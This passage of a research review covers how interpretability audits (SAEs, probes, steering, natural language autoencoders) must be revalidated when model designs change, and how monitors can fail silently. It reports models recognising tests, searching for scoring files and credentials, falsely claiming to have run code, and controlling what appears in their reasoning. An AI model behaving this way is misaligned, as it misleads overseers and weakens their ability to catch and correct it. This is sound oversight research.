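- Leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5 7B, where other tokens also have extreme values, the share was still 99.7%.
- *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's own suite of SAEs, leaves out activations with extreme lengths during training but gives no cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each removed about 0.8% of activations in the layers they tested.
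- *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains separate SAEs for extreme and ordinary tokens in DINOv2 and scales each group by its own constant.
- Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Users of a published SAE need to apply the same scaling and filtering that were used in its training. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was 1.03 times the total error on rescaled activations but 10.9 times on the original ones. An SAE trained without extreme tokens can't be expected to give meaningful features for them.

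Crosscoders have the same weakness. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Pythia-1.4B, only 3–4% of the top 50 features recurred. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised the share to 83–93%, while rescaling each input helped much less. This could matter for pairs such as GPT-OSS and a Qwen3 model, because a large direction that only one model has might look like an exclusive feature.

### Where to attach an SAE on newer designs

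*Qwen-Scope* provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models and hybrids with recurrent layers. The same training procedure worked for all seven, though the team also released wider dictionaries for the mixture-of-experts models. Extreme activations appeared most often in two ordinary transformers, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. This fits other researchers' finding that extreme activations are smaller in hybrids, but the models also differ in size and training.

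*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in two smaller Qwen3 models. The balance between sparsity and accuracy differed between these sites, so comparing a residual-stream SAE on one model with a block-output SAE on another would not separate the effect of architecture from the effect of site.

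None of these SAEs reads a recurrent state directly. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built one that does, mainly for the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5. Such a layer keeps a matrix S and updates it for every token:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The number α_t controls how much the layer forgets, and β_t controls how strongly it writes. Each write is the product of two vectors, k_t and v_t. WriteSAE builds each feature from two vectors with 256 numbers in total, so a feature has the same form as a single write. An ordinary SAE could treat the whole matrix as one long vector, but its features would then have 16,384 free entries and could mix several writes.

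Young tested the features by removing one of the model's writes and inserting a feature in its place. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in the 800-million-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this changed the predicted probabilities less than deleting the write did. The same was true at 88.1% of positions in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2. Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test, though. At one layer, the median change in the predictions was 0.40 with the feature and 1.09 with deletion, so the replacement was far from exact.

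For Gated DeltaNet, Young could also predict how a small change to the state would affect a token's score, by multiplying three quantities:

- how much of the change survives the later forgetting steps
- how well it matches the query that reads the state
- how well it matches the token's output vector

For eight features, the median R² between predicted and measured effects was 0.98. The formula did not carry over to Mamba-2, whose update has a different form, and replacement did no better than chance in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

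Features also seem to depend strongly on the seed here. Fewer than 1% matched across seeds at a cosine above 0.9, although each seed gave similar numbers of features of each broad type. That threshold is stricter than the usual 0.7, so this figure can't be compared directly with those for residual-stream SAEs. Still, a list of individual features from one run would be a poor basis for comparing Gated DeltaNet with Mamba-2.

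## What an audit must redo when the design changes

An interpretability audit uses probes, steering vectors, SAEs or similar tools to support a claim about one model's safety, usually shortly before its release. Developers often change the design between releases. The auditor then has to decide which results from the previous model still apply to the new one and which tools need testing again.

### What audits claim, and on what evidence

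Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, hidden misalignment running through all of a Claude model's behaviour is unlikely, based on the company's alignment assessment and, separately, on experience with earlier Claude models. The argument from experience assumes that new models resemble old ones, so a large design change would weaken it. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Evidence from activations matters because a model that recognizes a test could behave well only while the test lasts.

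Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several tools for reading internal representations, including SAE features and activation oracles. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. The auditors also used steering to suppress the model's representations of being tested. This modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. But Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may help the model spot misuse, in which case the steering removed a real safeguard.

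The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic monitored training with an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The team picked out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then flagged sampled training transcripts in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored.

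By September, the main tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts along with these descriptions. In one chat, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The NLA's description of the activations at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

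Anthropic rebuilds at least some of these tools. It trained the SAE on a snapshot of Mythos Preview, and an NLA begins as a copy of its target. But rebuilding a tool doesn't show how accurate it is. The September card's section on model internals gives no false-alarm or detection rates for the NLA on Mythos 5.1, and every activation in it comes from an early snapshot of the model. The April analyses also used various early versions, and Anthropic warns that the behaviour they show may not be typical of the final model. All these examples come from Anthropic, so they don't show what other developers do.

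The lack of error rates matters most when someone compares models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model found that internal signs of test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that the card hardly says how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. There is also a measurement problem. If the true rate is p, and the method flags a share s of real cases and a share f of the others, then

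reported rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

If 50% of examples are real cases and a method wrongly flags 6% of the rest, it flags 43% of all examples when it finds 80% of the real cases, and 36% when it finds 66%. A better readout on the newer model could therefore raise the measured rate as much as a real increase would.

### How a tool fails without an error message

A probe carried over to a new model of the same width still returns a number for every input, and an NLA would presumably still return fluent sentences. The software gives no warning that the output has lost its meaning.

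Suppose a probe has no offset, and its scores have mean 0 for benign requests and mean 3 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and catches 91% of harmful requests. The table shows the results of keeping that threshold on a new model. In the last row, the old direction is unrelated to harm in the new model, and all scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

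| Change in the new model | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| Activations half as long | 0.05% | 39% | 0.98 |
| Activations twice as long | 20.5% | 98.5% | 0.98 |
| Unrelated direction | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

Halving the activations halves the harmful mean to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 0.5. The threshold is then 0.29 standard deviations above the harmful mean, so 39% of harmful scores exceed it if the scores are normally distributed. AUROC doesn't change because rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so an auditor who reports only AUROC would miss the problem.

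The team that runs the monitor might think the monitor had improved. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful. With the original activations, the probe raises about 50,900 alarms per million requests, of which 1.8% are real. With activations half as long, it raises about 890, of which 44% are real. Reviewers would see far fewer false alarms, but the number of missed harmful requests would have risen from 88 to about 610.

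The failure in the last row is harder to notice because the false-alarm rate is exactly what the team expects. The team can discover that the probe no longer works only by testing it on harmful examples.

### A requalification procedure

Researchers already use most of the checks that an auditor needs, though often separately. The easiest is to list every component that differs between the two models, because each difference can cause a particular failure. A new chat template, for example, can change the position of the token that a probe should read. The list should include the optimizer and the numerical precision at which the model runs. A change in precision may be harmless. Wu and colleagues found an average steering effect of +4.9 in a 32-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision and +4.3 at 8-bit, with overlapping confidence intervals.

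The next check is to run the same ordinary text through both models and compare activation statistics at each layer. Useful statistics are the median length and its spread, the largest coordinates and the tokens they occur at, and the share of variance in the top direction. This comparison needs no labels and would expose the halved activations in the example. Rizwan and colleagues recommend measuring attention to the first token and the largest activation separately, because the two moved independently in their small models. Matching statistics don't guarantee that a tool still works, because a rotation can make a probe useless without changing these lengths or variances.

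The auditor then refits the tool, choosing the layer, token and steering strength on one set of examples and measuring performance on another. Using the same examples for both would inflate the result. When Wu and colleagues searched one model for the neurons most selective for a concept, the scores for the concept and for other text were about 6 standard deviations apart on the examples used for the search, but only about 2 apart on new ones. If the scores were normally distributed, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch practically every instance of the concept at a gap of 6, but only 64% at a gap of 2.

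Testing a steering vector at one strength is not enough, even when the strength is scaled to the average activation length, as Anthropic does. In the transcript where Mythos Preview searched for login credentials, suppressing an "unsafe and risky code" feature stopped the search, and the model did its task by ordinary means instead. Amplifying the feature also reduced the search, because the model treated it as dangerous and refused. In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. An auditor who tested two models at one strength each could therefore conclude that the feature had opposite roles in them, when the tests had only measured different points on the same response curve.

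Thresholds need recalibrating on the new model's own scores. With activations half as long, the 95th percentile of benign scores falls to 0.82, and using that as the threshold restores the 91% detection rate. This takes a fair number of benign examples, because the standard error of an estimated 5% false-alarm rate is 1.5 percentage points with 200 examples and 0.5 with 2,000. Percentile thresholds like the one for Mythos Preview adapt to a change of scale if the calibration scores come from the new model. But they always flag the same share of the calibration set, so they can't show whether a feature still tracks the concept.

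Checking that an auditing tool still works on a new design requires cases with a known answer. The auditor can train a copy of the new model to have a hidden bad behaviour, then give the copy to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated test of this kind, in which agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The behaviour has to be planted in the new design, because success on the old one is weak evidence that the tool still works. The investigators should also receive clean copies, to measure how often they report something that isn't there.

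Tests on planted behaviours give only limited evidence that an audit method works. A behaviour trained in deliberately may leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident. Small tests also can't rule out frequent misses. If a method finds the planted behaviour in 30 models out of 30, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 90% (95% confidence).

Finally, the auditor should compare the internal tools' results with those from methods that use only the model's outputs. These methods need much less rechecking after a design change because they don't depend on where the model stores information. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed the AI research abilities of Mythos 5.2 using API access and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. An internal tool adds little to the audit if it finds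 nothing that such tests miss.

Internal tools can find more, but they can also miss what is plain in the text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives the share of audit turns that showed signs of test awareness:

| Where the signs appeared | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Neither | 83.0% |

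Reading only the output would find awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns, while the activations indicated it in 6.8%. But the internal method clearly detected only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test (0.3% of all turns, out of 1.1%). The awareness may have been readable at other tokens, or the probes may miss many cases. The model's output already labels these turns, so an auditor could use them to check the probes on every new model.

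### Designs now in use or under development

Gated attention requires modest changes to an audit. Attention weights alone no longer show what a head contributes, because the gate scales the head's output. A token with 90% of the attention in a head whose gate is at 0.05 contributes with a weight of 0.045, less than the 0.1 of a token with only 10% in a fully open head. Tools that trace information through attention therefore have to record the gates too. Filters that drop extreme activations also need new cut-offs, because such activations are usually smaller in these models.

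Hybrid models have fewer attention maps to inspect. In Kimi K3, only the global layers have softmax weights, so attention maps cover about a quarter of the network. The model also has no position encoding, because the decay rate of its recurrent state already reflects word order, so tests that edit rotary angles or position vectors don't apply. An auditor could check the audit's coverage by planting a behaviour whose trigger comes thousands of tokens before the response, then blocking the global layers from attending to the trigger. Information about the trigger would then have to pass through the recurrent state, and a probe on the residual stream might not detect it until the model reads it out of that state.

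Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream itself. Rizwan and colleagues describe its attention residuals, which replace the running sum with a weighted average over the outputs of earlier groups of layers. In outline, layer ℓ receives

h_ℓ = Σ_i α_ℓi b_i

where b_i is the output of group i and the weights α_ℓi come from a softmax, so they add up to one. A steering vector v therefore no longer carries forward in full. Adding v to b_3 gives a later layer 0.5v if its weight on that group is 0.5, and only 0.02v if its weight is 0.02. Changing b_3 may also change the weights. A vector added to h_ℓ instead would reach only that layer directly. The auditor has to decide which of these to steer and measure how much of the vector reaches later layers. A probe has the same choice of sites, and its scores at one site can't be assumed to hold at the other.

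Byte-level input mainly affects probe thresholds and the positions where probes are read. Suppose a monitor flags a text if any position exceeds a threshold, and each position has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. If positions were independent, a text of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 9.5% of the time, and the same text as 4,000 bytes would do so 33% of the time. Neighbouring bytes are far from independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but a threshold from a token-based model would probably still be too low. Reading the probe only at the ends of words would reduce the number of positions.

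The hardest case would be a model that reasons in activations, where some or all of the intermediate steps are vectors that the network feeds back to itself without turning them into words. A probe fitted to activations at ordinary tokens may not work on these steps, because they correspond to no text. A person would also have no written version of these steps to check against the probe. The pipeline Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1 checks for differences between what the activations represent and what the model writes, so it would have much less to compare. An auditor could requalify a probe on problems with known intermediate results, such as multi-step arithmetic, by testing whether it detects each result at the right step. Passing this test wouldn't show that the probe can also detect a hidden intention.

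Written reasoning is also an imperfect check. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Refit, start again, or build more readable models

The case for refitting is that the same methods keep working on new models, as with Wu and colleagues' location probes and the Qwen team's SAEs. Anthropic also refitted its tools when it moved from one Claude model to the next, and by June it was using interpretability for a headline finding, that Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. Refitting requires fresh data, computing time and validation for every model. Refitting an NLA includes training two copies of the model with reinforcement learning. Refitting also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The truthfulness probe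 for Gemma 2, for example, performed near chance.

Other evidence supports treating every finding as specific to one model. Many SAE features don't recur even when only the random seed changes. Wu and colleagues found that some neurons respond most to numbers of a particular size, while others respond more and more as numbers grow. The first kind was common among the 30 best-fitting neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent among those in the Qwen models, so a general description of how language models represent numbers would be wrong for some of them. Still, steering worked in every model they tested once they had chosen the settings for each, so the evidence doesn't show that every audit must start from nothing or that experience with earlier models counts for little.

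Methods transfer fairly well between models, but individual features, thresholds and error rates often don't. An auditor can therefore reuse the methods and test questions from the last model, but has to repeat the measurements on the new one.

A third option is to make the model itself easier to read. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this to finished models by removing most of the connections between tokens. Their method gives each possible connection a gate that is either open or closed:

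A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), otherwise 0

The model multiplies its normal attention weights by these gates. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates, as long as the prediction loss stays below a chosen limit. If the loss exceeds the limit, the training rule puts more weight on prediction and less on closing gates.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, far fewer than one per token, and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. The loss limits were slightly above the original values, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. On simple tasks, the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components in the sparse models.

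This is good evidence that much of the attention in these models is unnecessary for predicting text, at least over short passages. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, so the method might hurt performance more in a model that has to find facts across a long document. The method also simplifies only attention, so the residual stream still needs probes and SAEs, which have to be refitted because the extra training changed the model.

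An audit of the sparse model also applies only to the sparse model. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 made some neurons lose their function, and removing attention connections could have similar effects. So the developer would have to release the sparse version, or show that the original behaves the same way for the same reasons, which is about as hard as auditing the original. Weight-sparse transformers avoid this problem if the developer deploys them directly. Training keeps most of their weights at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. But the developer has to choose this design before training, and scattered zeros give little speedup on current chips, which are built for dense matrices.
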